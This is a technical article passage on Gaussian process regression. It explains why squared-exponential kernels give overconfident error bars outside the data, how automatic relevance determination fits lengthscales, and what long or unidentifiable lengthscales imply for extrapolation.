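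The diagonal example from the opening section is a case of this, since all its training inputs satisfy x₁ − x₂ = 0. Even if the user measured the function everywhere on that diagonal, the variance at a perpendicular distance of ρ lengthscales would be σ_f²(1 − exp(−ρ²)). At (1, 9), with both lengthscales at 2 as before, that is 99.97% of the maximum. When inputs vary exactly together, the error bars therefore stay wide for combinations that break the pattern. If the inputs scatter even slightly around the line, the error bars away from it can in principle become narrow, although this may take a very large number of precise measurements.

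### Why a Matérn kernel behaves differently

For a Matérn kernel of order ν, Karvonen and Oates prove a lower bound on the variance. If the nearest input to x is at distance δ ≤ 1, the variance at x is at least Cδ²ᵛ. The constant C does not depend on the number or position of the inputs, so adding measurements farther away than δ does not lower the bound. For order 3/2, halving δ lowers it by a factor of eight.

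The proof puts a bump function at x, just narrow enough to be zero at every measured input. Every weighted sum of its observed values is then zero, so the error at x is the full height of the bump. The Matérn kernel's function space contains such bumps, and their norm grows only as a power of 1/δ. The squared-exponential kernel's space contains none, because its functions are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. For a Matérn kernel of order 1/2 with one input variable, the prediction beyond the last measurement depends only on that measurement, and the variance is σ_f²(1 − exp(−2r)).

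The two kinds of kernel differ in their spectral density, which describes how the function's variance divides between slow and fast oscillations. Karvonen (2021), in *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels*, uses results from harmonic analysis to show that if the density falls exponentially or faster with frequency ω, the function space contains no bumps, and data on a small region drive the variance to zero everywhere. The squared-exponential density falls much faster than exponentially, like exp(−ℓ²ω²/2), whereas Matérn densities fall only as a power of ω. Densities such as exp(−√ω) lie in between. Their kernels have infinitely many derivatives, but their function spaces still contain bumps, so the problem comes from analyticity rather than smoothness as such.

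If a function is in the kernel's space and the prior mean is zero, the prediction error is at most the function's size times √v, where v is the predicted variance. A small variance therefore guarantees a small error, up to a constant. But the same paper shows that on any interval the squared-exponential kernel's space contains no polynomials except zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover even nonzero constants or straight lines. The Matérn spaces contain every polynomial on a bounded region.

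### Noise, rounding and the small term that software adds

With noisy measurements, the variance still goes to zero everywhere as the inputs fill some region densely, because many noisy measurements close together average out to one precise measurement. Karvonen and Oates give no rate for this case, and the decline can be extremely slow. In the earlier example with ten inputs between 1 and 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the variance at x = −2 from 0.001 to about 0.75. Increasing the number of measurements from ten to ten thousand lowers it only to about 0.5, because each higher derivative is much harder to estimate from noisy values over a short interval.

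With noise-free data, such as the output of a deterministic simulation, the covariance matrix K can become too ill-conditioned for a computer to invert accurately. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures how much rounding errors can grow during inversion. Two points a tenth of a lengthscale apart have correlation 0.995, which gives a condition number of 400. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so it can handle condition numbers up to about 10¹⁶. Karvonen and Oates exceeded that limit with eight points spaced evenly over an interval of length 1, using a lengthscale of 2. For 21 points, they prove that the condition number is at least 1.28 × 10²⁴.

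Narrow error bars are closely related to an ill-conditioned kernel matrix. After a point is added, the matrix's condition number is at least the prior variance divided by the predictive variance at that point before the measurement. So if the predictive variance at an input is tiny, adding that input makes the matrix nearly singular, because the new row is almost a linear combination of the old ones.

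Software avoids the problem by adding a small constant, called a nugget or jitter, to the diagonal of K. In the formulas, this is the same as assuming a little noise. With a signal variance of 1, the default is 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch, two widely used Python libraries. Even values this small change the error bars a great deal. For inputs between 1 and 2 and a lengthscale of 2, the approximate variances at x = −2 are as follows:

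| Noise variance in the model | Measurements | Variance at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

GPyTorch's default safeguard against rounding widens the band in the heating example, so the error drops from 58 standard deviations to between three and four. The prediction is still misleading, but much less so. Karvonen and Oates object to relying on this safeguard. They think a user with little prior knowledge should not pick a kernel that can be computed only by adding artificial noise to the model, when a rougher kernel would have been stable without it.

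*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* points out that the best predictions on a given dataset may come at a very long lengthscale, and that rounding errors or the added noise can keep the software from finding this solution.

### Why fitting the lengthscale is not a cure

A shorter lengthscale widens the band, because the query point is then more lengthscales away from the data. Karvonen and Oates argue that fitting ℓ to the data still can't solve the problem, because shrinking ℓ as data arrive slows the decline of the variance over the whole domain but does not stop it. For example, if the lengthscale shrinks roughly as 1/√n, it can be about a quarter of the length of the domain with 100 noise-free points. The bound then puts the variance below one millionth everywhere, even if all 100 points lie in the leftmost tenth of the domain. With a Matérn kernel of order 3/2, the variance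 falls at a comparable rate only where the inputs fill the domain. Fitting the signal variance doesn't solve the problem either, because it multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere.

Their conclusion depends on how fast the lengthscale shrinks. If ℓ shrank in proportion to the spacing between the points, an unsampled region would soon be hundreds of lengthscales away, and the band there would reach its full width. But the data don't force ℓ to shrink that way. The fit uses only points from the sampled region, and where the function looks smooth there, a long lengthscale describes it well. In the heating example, the measurements contain no trace of the threshold. So a user can't count on the fit to widen the band. The next section explains how the fit sets the lengthscales.

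### An old objection

The mathematics goes back to work by Kolmogorov in 1941 and Wiener in 1949 on predicting the future of a random process from its past. Statisticians working on kriging later used it to criticize the squared-exponential kernel. Handcock and Stein (1993), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Kriging*, wrote that the squared-exponential model "will rarely represent natural phenomena", because its functions are infinitely differentiable. When they fitted the Matérn family, with its order left free and a constant mean, to 52 elevations measured on a hillside, nearly all the probability fell on orders between 0.5 and 1.5, far from the infinite order of the squared-exponential. The estimated functions became smoother when the mean included more explanatory terms, so the order partly reflects what the mean leaves out.

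Stein's 1999 book states that observing the process continuously over any interval before time 0, however short, is enough to predict it perfectly at all later times. Stein acknowledged that nobody observes a process continuously. Karvonen and Oates see their contribution as answering this objection, since their bounds hold for a finite number of points.

A kernel has the no-empty-ball property if the variance at a point goes to zero only when the sampled inputs come arbitrarily close to that point. In *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, Vazquez and Bect (2009) prove that the Matérn kernels have this property and the squared-exponential kernel lacks it, so its variance can go to zero at a point even when no inputs are nearby. They had introduced the property in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) to study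 a search method for functions that take a lot of time or money to evaluate. Expected improvement fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far and measures next where the model predicts the largest average gain over the best value found. It relies on the error bars to identify where the function might still differ from the model's predictions.

Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, shows how a search can fail when the error bars collapse. The search looks for the minimum of −exp(−x²) between −1 and 1, using the kernel exp(−x²). It starts at the minimum, x = 0, tries −0.63, 0.77, 0.23 and −0.1, and then closes in on its starting point. The sixth input is 0.0036 and the tenth is about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Computing with only about 16 digits would have been useless here, so Yarotsky used 300. If the function is given a deeper minimum somewhere the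 search never goes, while staying infinitely differentiable, the search makes exactly the same moves and never finds the new minimum. Yarotsky adds that practical searches may stop too early for this to matter, and that occasionally measuring a point from a fixed, evenly spread list would restore the guarantee of finding the minimum.

### How far the criticism reaches

Karvonen and Oates grant that there is ample evidence that the kernel often works, and that it is far less dangerous with noisy data than with noise-free data. The table of noise variances supports the second point, at least for inputs that span a short interval. They also give reasons for the kernel's popularity. Its formula is simple to differentiate and integrate. Under mild conditions, it is also the only kernel depending on straight-line distance that splits into a product of one-input kernels, which makes a separate lengthscale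 for each input especially natural. They recommend using it only where there are compelling reasons to think the function is extremely smooth, and never as a default.

A narrow band beyond the data can be right if the function really is as smooth as the squared-exponential kernel assumes. The output of a simulation, for example, may be analytic in its inputs. But this smoothness is hard to check. Rasmussen and Williams remark that, with a finite number of noisy observations, it is probably very hard to distinguish a Matérn kernel of order 7/2 or more from the squared-exponential. Both can describe the sampled region equally well, but only the squared-exponential has a variance that vanishes outside it, so the width of the band there comes largely from the user's choice of kernel.

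## How does automatic relevance determination choose a lengthscale for each input?

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) sets the lengthscales to the values that make the observed data most probable under the model. Although fitted only to data from the sampled region, these lengthscales also determine how far a trend continues beyond it and how soon the error bars widen.

### From neural networks to Gaussian processes

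Automatic relevance determination began in the early 1990s, when David MacKay and Radford Neal were developing Bayesian methods for neural networks. They gave each input a hyperparameter that controlled the typical size of all the weights leading out of it. If the data favoured tiny weights for an input, that input had almost no influence on the network's output. A demonstration script hosted by GeneNetwork applies the method to a network with three inputs and two hidden units. All three inputs start with the same hyperparameter value, and the script alternates between training the weights and re-estimating the hyperparameters.

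Neal also showed that a large class of neural networks becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without limit. Williams and Rasmussen applied automatic relevance determination to Gaussian processes in their 1995 NIPS paper, *Gaussian Processes for Regression*. Their kernel multiplies the squared difference in each input by a weight w_j, which equals 1/ℓ_j² in the notation used here. An irrelevant input should get a small weight, and therefore a long lengthscale. The Gaussian process has no network weights to train, because its formulas average over the functions exactly, so only the hyperparameters need to be set.

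### What the fit maximises

The marginal likelihood is the probability density of the observed data given the hyperparameters, with the unknown function averaged out. Write C = K + σ_n² I for the covariance matrix of the observations and |C| for its determinant. Then

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log|C| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures data fit. It is close to zero when the observations depart from the prior mean in ways that C makes likely, and very negative when they don't. The second term, −½ log|C|, penalizes complexity. The determinant is large when a model spreads its probability over many different datasets, which leaves little for each one. The third term is a constant.

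*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) plots the predictive mean for three lengthscales on one dataset. The shortest lengthscale fits the points almost exactly, but the middle one has a higher marginal likelihood.

Two observations with the same value of input 1 but different values of input 2 are enough to show how the terms work. The prior mean is 0, the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The table omits the constant term.

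| Lengthscale of input 2 | Covariance of the two function values | Complexity penalty | Log likelihood if the outputs are 1 and 1 | Log likelihood if the outputs are 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far shorter than the gap | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Equal to the gap | 0.61 | −0.09 | −0.50 | −1.94 |
| Far longer than the gap | 1 | −0.78 | 0.30 | −9.22 |

If the outputs agree, the data are 3.7 times as probable under the longest lengthscale as under the shortest. If they disagree, the data are about 3,700 times as probable under the shortest, because when input 2 makes no difference, the gap between the outputs can only be noise.

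The values in the penalty column fall from top to bottom whatever the outputs are. More generally, a matrix inequality due to Oppenheim guarantees that the penalty never rises when one lengthscale grows and the other hyperparameters stay fixed. The penalty therefore favours a longer lengthscale for every input, and only a loss of data fit can counteract this. If an input does not help to explain the outputs, increasing its lengthscale worsens the fit very little, so the lengthscale grows until the kernel barely distinguishes one value of the input from another.

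mogp-emulator's *Example*, from the manual of a software package for modelling simulations, has seven points and two inputs. The outputs are sin(10x₁). Sorted by the first input they trace a smooth wave: 0.84, 0.72, −0.50, −0.96, 0.05, 0.98, 0.41. Sorted by the second they jump about: 0.05, 0.84, 0.72, 0.98, −0.96, 0.41, −0.50. A model that used the second input would need a short lengthscale to follow those jumps, and would pay the penalty for it. The manual reports that the fitted response is insensitive to the second input.

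### The gradient

Williams and Rasmussen also showed how to maximise this quantity without trying out a grid of values, by computing its slope with respect to each hyperparameter. For a lengthscale the slope is

∂ log p / ∂ℓ_j = ½ αᵀ (∂K/∂ℓ_j) α − ½ trace(C⁻¹ ∂K/∂ℓ_j),

where α = C⁻¹(y − m) is the same vector that appears in the predictive mean, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part is the change in data fit and the second is the change in the penalty. For the squared-exponential kernel, the entry of ∂K/∂ℓ_j for training points a and b is

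K_ab (x_aj − x_bj)² / ℓ_j³.

A pair of points therefore affects the slope for input j only if the points differ in that input and their covariance K_ab is not negligible. Inverting C takes time proportional to n³. After that, computing the slope for each lengthscale takes time roughly proportional to n², so an extra input adds little to the time each step takes.

### The fitting procedure

mogp-emulator's *Procedure* starts with standardising: subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Standardising makes one starting value reasonable for every input, and it stops an input recorded in large units from getting a large lengthscale for that reason alone.

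The next step is to choose starting values. For a robot-arm problem, Williams and Rasmussen drew the logarithm of each weight at random between −3 and 0, which puts the lengthscales between 1 and 4.5. According to *Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, a good value is often comparable to the input's range in the training data, because many functions that people model have few turning points.

In *Gaussian Kernel Hyperparameters*, the blogger arob5 suggests keeping the lengthscale between the smallest and the largest distance between training points, since the data give no information about values outside that range. The lower bound is about right, because once the lengthscale is so short that all the points are unrelated, shortening it further changes nothing. The upper bound can do harm. In the earlier straight-line example, with inputs from 0 to 10, a lengthscale of 30 carried the trend well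 past the data. The post's upper bound would be about 7 in the notation used here (its kernel omits the factor of one half), which rules out that fit.

The program then follows the gradient uphill, usually with a standard optimiser such as conjugate gradients. Most software optimises the logarithms of the hyperparameters, which keeps the hyperparameters positive and lets the optimiser change them in proportion to their size. *Gaussian Processes*, the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes log-transformed values as typically easier for gradient methods to handle.

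The next step is to repeat the optimization from different starting points. In scikit-learn, the first run starts at the values the user gave. If the user asks for more runs, they start at random points within the allowed bounds, and the program keeps the run with the highest marginal likelihood. mogp-emulator adds a last step of validating the model's predictions before using the lengthscales to judge which inputs matter.

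When there are very many inputs, mogp-emulator recommends a procedure that Welch and colleagues published in 1992. All inputs start with one shared lengthscale, and an input gets its own only if that improves the likelihood enough.

### Two demonstrations

Nabney's script *demgpard.m*, in the MATLAB toolbox Netlab, is a standard teaching example. It draws 100 values of input 1 uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Input 2 is input 1 plus noise of standard deviation 0.05, and input 3 is random and unrelated to the target. The target is sin(2πx₁) plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The script then fits a squared-exponential model with 30 iterations of conjugate gradients.

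Because input 2 is a close copy of input 1, a model could predict fairly well from input 2 alone. But an error of 0.05 in the position along the sine wave becomes an error of up to 0.31 in its height. Using input 2 in place of input 1 would therefore raise the apparent noise from 0.1 to about 0.24 and lower the marginal likelihood.

The script prints the fitted values only when run, but Nabney's commentary in it describes a large inverse lengthscale for input 1, an intermediate one for input 2 and a small one for input 3. Nabney explains that the last is not zero because, in any finite dataset, an unrelated input can correlate with the target by chance.

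Williams and Rasmussen do give numbers for a similar test, in which the task is to predict the position of a robot arm's hand from two joint angles. The model also gets four other inputs: a copy of each angle with added noise of standard deviation 0.02, and two columns of pure noise with standard deviation 1. After fitting to 200 examples, the weights for one of the two position coordinates were as follows.

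| Input | Weight w | Lengthscale 1/√w |
|---|---|---|
| First angle | 0.243 | 2.0 |
| Second angle | 0.237 | 2.1 |
| One noisy copy | 0.0639 | 4.0 |
| Other noisy copy | 0.0007 | 38 |
| Pure noise | 0.00000232 | 660 |
| Pure noise | 0.00000170 | 770 |

The fitted noise variance was 0.0022, close to the true 0.0025. The four useless inputs raised the test error only from 1.126 to 1.138, on a scale where 1.0 is the lowest error the noise allows. The test points came from the same distribution as the training points, so these results are evidence about interpolation but not extrapolation.

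The noisy copies carry no information once the true angles are known, yet one of them kept a lengthscale only twice that of the angles. Williams and Rasmussen noticed that the weights of the copies shrank slowly during the fit, and concluded that such a small input error has little effect on the likelihood. The exact values at the bottom of the table matter little, since multiplying the lengthscale of 660 by ten would change a typical covariance by about two parts in a million.

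### Several peaks

The marginal likelihood can have more than one peak, so the lengthscales a gradient method finds can depend on where it starts. The scikit-learn guide shows an example with two peaks. One has a long lengthscale and a high noise level, so the model treats all the variation in the data as noise. The other has a short lengthscale and little noise, so the model attributes most of the variation to the function. The second peak has the higher likelihood, but the optimiser ends at the first from some starting points.

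Williams describes such peaks as different interpretations of the data. If the sample is small, the two models may be hard to tell apart within the range of the data, but their predictions differ outside it. The model with the long lengthscale continues a nearly flat line. Its error bars can stay narrow far from the data because it has averaged many noisy points, and distance hardly reduces their covariance with the new point. The model with the short lengthscale soon returns to the prior mean, and its error bars widen to their full prior width. The choice of starting value can therefore determine whether an extrapolation looks confident. That choice is also one suspected cause of the failure on the falling line in GPyTorch, described earlier.

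Restarts help, but they offer little protection when there are many inputs. Ten random starts explore the space of two or three hyperparameters fairly well, but they hardly explore the space of twenty-three.

### Flat stretches

Where the likelihood is nearly flat, the optimiser stops or drifts for reasons unrelated to the data. The formula for ∂K/∂ℓ_j shows that this can happen when lengthscales are too short, because every K_ab with a ≠ b is then almost zero and so is the slope. It can also happen when a lengthscale is very long, because the factor 1/ℓ_j³ makes the slope tiny.

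*The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) bounds the slope of the prediction error for models that predict from only the nearest training points. The bound contains a factor of 1/ℓ, so the error surface flattens as the lengthscale ℓ grows. Common rules of thumb make this worse because they set ℓ in proportion to the typical distance between points, which grows with the number of inputs. Working with log ℓ removes one factor of 1/ℓ from the slope, which is a second reason for software to use logarithms.

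### Many inputs

The flat stretch at the short end matters most when there are many inputs. If two points lie at random in a cube with sides of length 1, their expected squared distance is D/6, where D is the number of inputs. The typical distance therefore grows as the square root of D. GPyTorch starts its lengthscales at 0.69 by default, and at that value the typical covariance, relative to the signal variance, falls like this:

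| Number of inputs | Typical distance | Squared-exponential | Matérn, order 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.00000003 | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 5.77 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000001 |

At 200 inputs, the squared-exponential covariance between different points is near the limit of double-precision arithmetic. K is then numerically a multiple of the identity matrix, so the model treats all observations as unrelated. It predicts the prior mean with a standard deviation of σ_f almost everywhere, including between its training points. It also cannot separate signal from noise, because the likelihood depends on σ_f and σ_n only through the sum σ_f² + σ_n². The error bars are therefore wide rather than overconfident, but the predictions carry no information.

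Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tested when lengthscales fail to train. They fitted models to 500 random points from two synthetic functions, with 50 to 600 inputs. When the lengthscales started at 0.69, the squared-exponential model failed at 200 inputs. Its lengthscales hardly moved, and its mean squared error was about 1, compared with below 0.2 in successful fits. The Matérn model of order 5/2, whose covariance falls more slowly, did not fail until 600 inputs. When the lengthscales started at √D, where D is the number of inputs, neither model failed at any size tested.

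The work belongs to Bayesian optimisation, which includes the expected-improvement searches of the previous section. Researchers had long believed that such searches break down beyond about 20 inputs, which Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, attribute to the model's assumptions rather than the number of inputs. They found that with 24 inputs and a lengthscale of 0.5, even 5,000 evenly spread points were nearly uncorrelated under the model.

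One remedy is to put a prior on the lengthscales. The fit then maximises the log marginal likelihood plus the log of the prior density, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Hvarfner and colleagues give each log ℓ_j a normal prior and add ½ log D to its mean, which multiplies the typical lengthscale by √D. With their settings, two random points have a covariance of about 0.14 at the most probable lengthscale, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. They also fix the signal variance at 1 for standardised outputs, because the fitted value tends to shrink as a search gathers highly correlated points, and a smaller signal variance narrows the error bars.

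With these changes, the plain method matched or beat specialised methods on most of the benchmarks, which had up to 6,392 inputs. BoTorch, a widely used library for such searches, has since made the scaled prior its default.

### Prior or data?

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tested how a prior affects the fitted lengthscale. They sampled a function of 1,000 inputs from a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 0.5 and started the fit at 0.69. Without a prior, the lengthscale stayed at 0.69. With a prior and one observation, it moved to the prior's peak, and with ten observations it settled between the peak and the true value.

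A prior can also keep the estimated lengthscale away from its true value. Papenmeier and colleagues tested an older BoTorch default prior, which peaks at one third, on functions of 50 inputs with a true lengthscale of 1. The estimates stayed near one third even with 1,000 observations. Plain maximum likelihood did not have this bias, but its estimates varied widely when data were scarce. On real benchmarks, it matched the scaled prior once they started the lengthscales at √D/10, where D is the number of inputs, and had the search try points close to the best one so far.

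However, good search results are weak evidence that the fitted model is accurate. On problems with around 1,000 inputs, Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the success to searching near good points already found rather than to a well-fitted model. They add that two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long lengthscales.

If lengthscales grow faster than √D, where D is the number of inputs, all scaled distances shrink to zero as D increases and the prior contains only constant functions. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore tried the smoothest alternative, a linear model, after mapping the inputs onto a sphere to keep the search from running to the edges. It matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 inputs, so good results on those tasks don't show that the squared-exponential lengthscales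 were right.

### Lengthscales that the data cannot settle

Even with sensible starting values, the data may leave some combinations of lengthscales undetermined. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) point out in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* that the likelihood depends on the lengthscales only through the scaled distances between pairs of training points. Two sets of lengthscales that give the same distances therefore have the same likelihood, but they can give different predictions at a new point.

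The diagonal example from the opening section is an extreme case. Its two inputs always change by the same amount, so the squared scaled distance between two training points is (1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂²) times the squared change. The sum in brackets is ½ when both lengthscales are 2, and also when the first is √2 and the second is infinite. Data on the diagonal therefore cannot favour either model, however many points there are. At (1, 9), the first model gives an error bar of almost full width. In the second model, (1, 9) is equivalent to (1, 1), so without noise the prediction is the value observed there and the error bar is zero.

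The pair the fit returns depends on the starting point or the prior. A prior can make the answer stable, but it adds no information from the data, as Tang and colleagues stress.

Such a direction always exists when the number of inputs, D, exceeds the number of pairs of points, n(n − 1)/2. Ten points make 45 pairs, so a model with 46 or more inputs has at least one such direction. With enough data, one is no longer guaranteed, but there can still be directions that barely change any distance, and the likelihood is nearly flat along them.

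Tang and colleagues therefore compared a shared lengthscale with one per input. They drew functions from processes whose true lengthscales differed between inputs, so the shared-lengthscale model was wrong by construction. It still gave higher probability to held-out values at every dimension and sample size they reported, though the gap generally narrowed with more data. In searches over 100 inputs, it also found better median values when the true lengthscales differed mildly or moderately. The result reversed at extreme differences, where the true lengthscales varied by a factor of up to 199. The shared lengthscale had its clearest gains on three of six practical benchmarks, and one of the other three somewhat favoured separate lengthscales.

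## What does a long lengthscale say about an input outside its observed range?

A long fitted lengthscale means that the output hardly changed with that input over the values in the training data. But the kernel applies the same lengthscale at every value of the input, so the model treats the function as nearly flat along that input everywhere. Its error bars therefore barely widen in that direction.

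Suppose a model has two inputs, σ_f = 1 and a prior mean of 0. Its only observation is a noise-free value of 0 at the point (0, 0), and the user has only seen input 2 between 0 and 1. More observations from that range could only narrow the error bars. The table shows the posterior standard deviation at three values of input 2, with input 1 still at 0.

| Lengthscale of input 2 | Correlation across the observed range | At input 2 = 5 | At input 2 = 20 | At input 2 = 100 |
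|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999995 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All three models are almost flat within the observed range. At an input of 20, the model with a lengthscale of 10 has an error bar of nearly full width, but for the model with a lengthscale of 100, that input is only a fifth of a lengthscale from the data.

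Suppose the true function rises by 0.1 for each unit of input 2. It changes by only 0.1 over the observed range, but when input 2 is 20 its value is 2. All three models predict 0 there. The error of 2 is two predictive standard deviations if the lengthscale is 10, ten if it is 100 and a hundred if it is 1,000.

### Can the data tell 10 from 100?

The slope along input 2 has standard deviation σ_f/ℓ₂, so the typical change across the observed range is 0.1 with a lengthscale of 10 and 0.01 with a lengthscale of 100. Noise easily hides this difference. For example, if two measurements with noise variance 0.1 have the same value of input 1 and lie at opposite ends of the range of input 2, equal outputs are only about 2% more probable under the longer lengthscale.

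Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Fisher information for 1/ℓ₂², which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of that parameter. The bound is a constant times the sum, over all pairs of training points, of the fourth power of their difference in input 2. Halving the range of input 2 therefore cuts the bound to a sixteenth.

Precise measurements do distinguish the lengthscales, but this can make extrapolation worse. Two equal, noise-free outputs at opposite ends of the range are ten times as probable under a lengthscale of 100 as under 10, and ten times as probable again under 1,000. As the data show more precisely that the function is flat between 0 and 1, the fitted lengthscale grows and the error bars at 20 shrink.

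mogp-emulator's seven-run example, whose output sin(10x₁) ignores input 2, shows this with real fitted values. Input 2 runs from 0.11 to 0.91, and the fitted lengthscales are 0.16 for input 1 and 48.6 for input 2. Now suppose the simulator also added x₂ − 1 to its output whenever x₂ exceeded 1. The seven outputs would be the same, and so would the fit. At the point (0.3667, 5), the model would predict roughly −0.5 with a standard deviation of at most 0.08σ_f, but the true value would be 3.5. With σ_f near 1, which suits outputs between −1 and 1, the error is more than 40 standard deviations.

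The same thing can happen with kernels that are not analytic. In the one-observation example, a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 with a lengthscale of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.31 at input 2 = 20. This is larger than the 0.20 from the squared-exponential kernel, but still far too small for a true value of 2.

If the input has no effect anywhere, the narrow error bars are correct, as they were for the two columns of random numbers in the robot-arm test. One of those columns got a lengthscale of 660, though ten times that value would have fitted the data equally well. The standard deviation 660 units from the nearest observation is 0.80σ_f with a lengthscale of 660 and 0.10σ_f with a lengthscale of 6,600. The width of the error bars far outside the data can therefore depend on where the optimiser happens to stop.

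### An input that never varied

Suppose a chemist measures the yield of a reaction at many temperatures but always at a pressure of 1 bar. The pressure difference between any two training points is zero, so the pressure lengthscale has no effect on the covariance matrix or the marginal likelihood. The gradient of the marginal likelihood with respect to that lengthscale is therefore zero, and the fit returns the starting value, or the peak of the prior if the user supplied one.

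At a new pressure, the kernel multiplies every covariance with the training data by the same factor, w = exp(−Δ²/2ℓ²), where Δ is the distance from 1 bar. If the model predicts μ₀ with variance v₀ at 1 bar, then at the new pressure

μ = m + w(μ₀ − m) and v = σ_f² − w²(σ_f² − v₀).

Suppose σ_f = 1, the prior mean is 0, and at some temperature the model predicts a yield of 2 units at the observed pressure with almost no uncertainty. Its prediction for the same temperature at 2 bar then depends on the pressure lengthscale, which the data did not constrain.

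| Treatment of pressure | Prediction at 2 bar | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthscale 0.69, GPyTorch's default start | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Lengthscale 10 | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| Input left out of the model | 2.00 | 0.00 |

All three fit the training data equally well. Deleting an input, as in the last row, is the same as giving it an infinite lengthscale, although it may look harmless when the column never changes. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* warns that if users fix unimportant inputs at chosen values to save simulation runs, the resulting model strictly speaking cannot predict the simulator's output at any other values of those inputs.

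Another option in the manual is to let the unimportant inputs vary, leave them out of the model and add a noise term for the variation they cause. This term covers only the variation in the training runs, so it does not grow if someone later moves one of those inputs far outside its observed range.

### Two inputs that always moved together

The diagonal example showed that data in which two inputs always change by the same amount determine only the sum 1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂². Two models with the same likelihood can therefore have error bars of different widths or, worse, make opposite predictions with zero predictive variance.

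Suppose the eleven training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (10, 10), and the output at (t, t) is t, measured without noise. The prior mean is 0 and σ_f is 6. The user wants a prediction at (1, 9).

| Lengthscales of inputs 1 and 2 | Prediction at (1, 9) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| √2 and infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Infinite and √2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.09 | 6.0 |

At (1, 9), the first model predicts the value observed at (1, 1), and the second predicts the value observed at (9, 9). The model with equal lengthscales has an error bar wide enough to include both predictions.

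Tang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity affects the covariance between the training data and almost every new point. They also give an argument for the shared lengthscale. Suppose the data cannot distinguish between two models slightly to either side of it, and one of them is right. The shared-lengthscale prediction then has nearly the lowest worst-case error possible without knowing which one. This result holds only for small departures. In the table, the departures are as large as possible, and the shared-lengthscale model predicts 0.09, while the best compromise between 1 and 9 is 5. Its prediction at (1, 9) is therefore poor, but its wide error bar protects the user.

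### Does a long lengthscale mean an unimportant input?

The name "automatic relevance determination" suggests that 1/ℓ_j measures how much input j matters. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, tested this with eight inputs that matter equally. The output is a sum of eight sine curves, one for each input, plus noise of standard deviation 0.3:

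y = f₁(x₁) + … + f₈(x₈) + ε, with f_j(x_j) = A_j sin(φ_j x_j).

Each input is uniform between −1 and 1. The frequencies φ_j increase in equal steps from π/10 to π. Over the input range, the curve is almost a straight line at the lowest frequency and completes a full wave at the highest. Piironen and Vehtari set each amplitude A_j so that every curve has a variance of 1, which makes the inputs equally important in terms of squared error. They fitted a squared-exponential model with eight lengthscales to 300 points and averaged the results over 200 random datasets. Inputs with nearly straight curves got much lower values of 1/ℓ than those with wavy curves. In a repeat of the test, described in the next part, the relevance of half of the inputs was close to zero.

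The lengthscale depends on how much a function bends as well as on how steep it is. A random function from a squared-exponential process has a typical slope of σ_f/ℓ and a typical second derivative of √3 σ_f/ℓ², so the ratio of the second derivative to the slope is √3/ℓ. This ratio is zero for a steep straight line, which therefore needs a long lengthscale together with a large σ_f. A wave needs a short lengthscale because its second derivative is large relative to its slope. When one model contains both kinds of effect, they share a single σ_f, and the inputs with straight effects get the long lengthscales.

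*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* gives an extreme example with a single input. The true function is x + 0.1 sin(2πx), so the input completely determines the output apart from noise. The experiment used a Matérn kernel and chose the hyperparameters by how well the model predicted each observation from the others. When the noise was above a certain level, the only optimum had a very long lengthscale, and the model fitted only the straight line. At intermediate noise there was also a second optimum, where the model fitted both the line and the sine wave.

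A tutorial by Patel (2021), *Automatic relevance determination (ARD)*, uses 400 points and three inputs, each with a standard deviation of about 1 and a roughly linear effect. The inputs' correlations with the output are 0.74, 0.48 and 0.07, and their fitted lengthscales are 22, 33 and 143. The lengthscales rank the inputs correctly because, with a common σ_f, the inverse lengthscale tracks the slope. But even the strongest input has a lengthscale several times longer than the range of its data, and a rule that discards inputs with lengthscales above 10 would discard all three.

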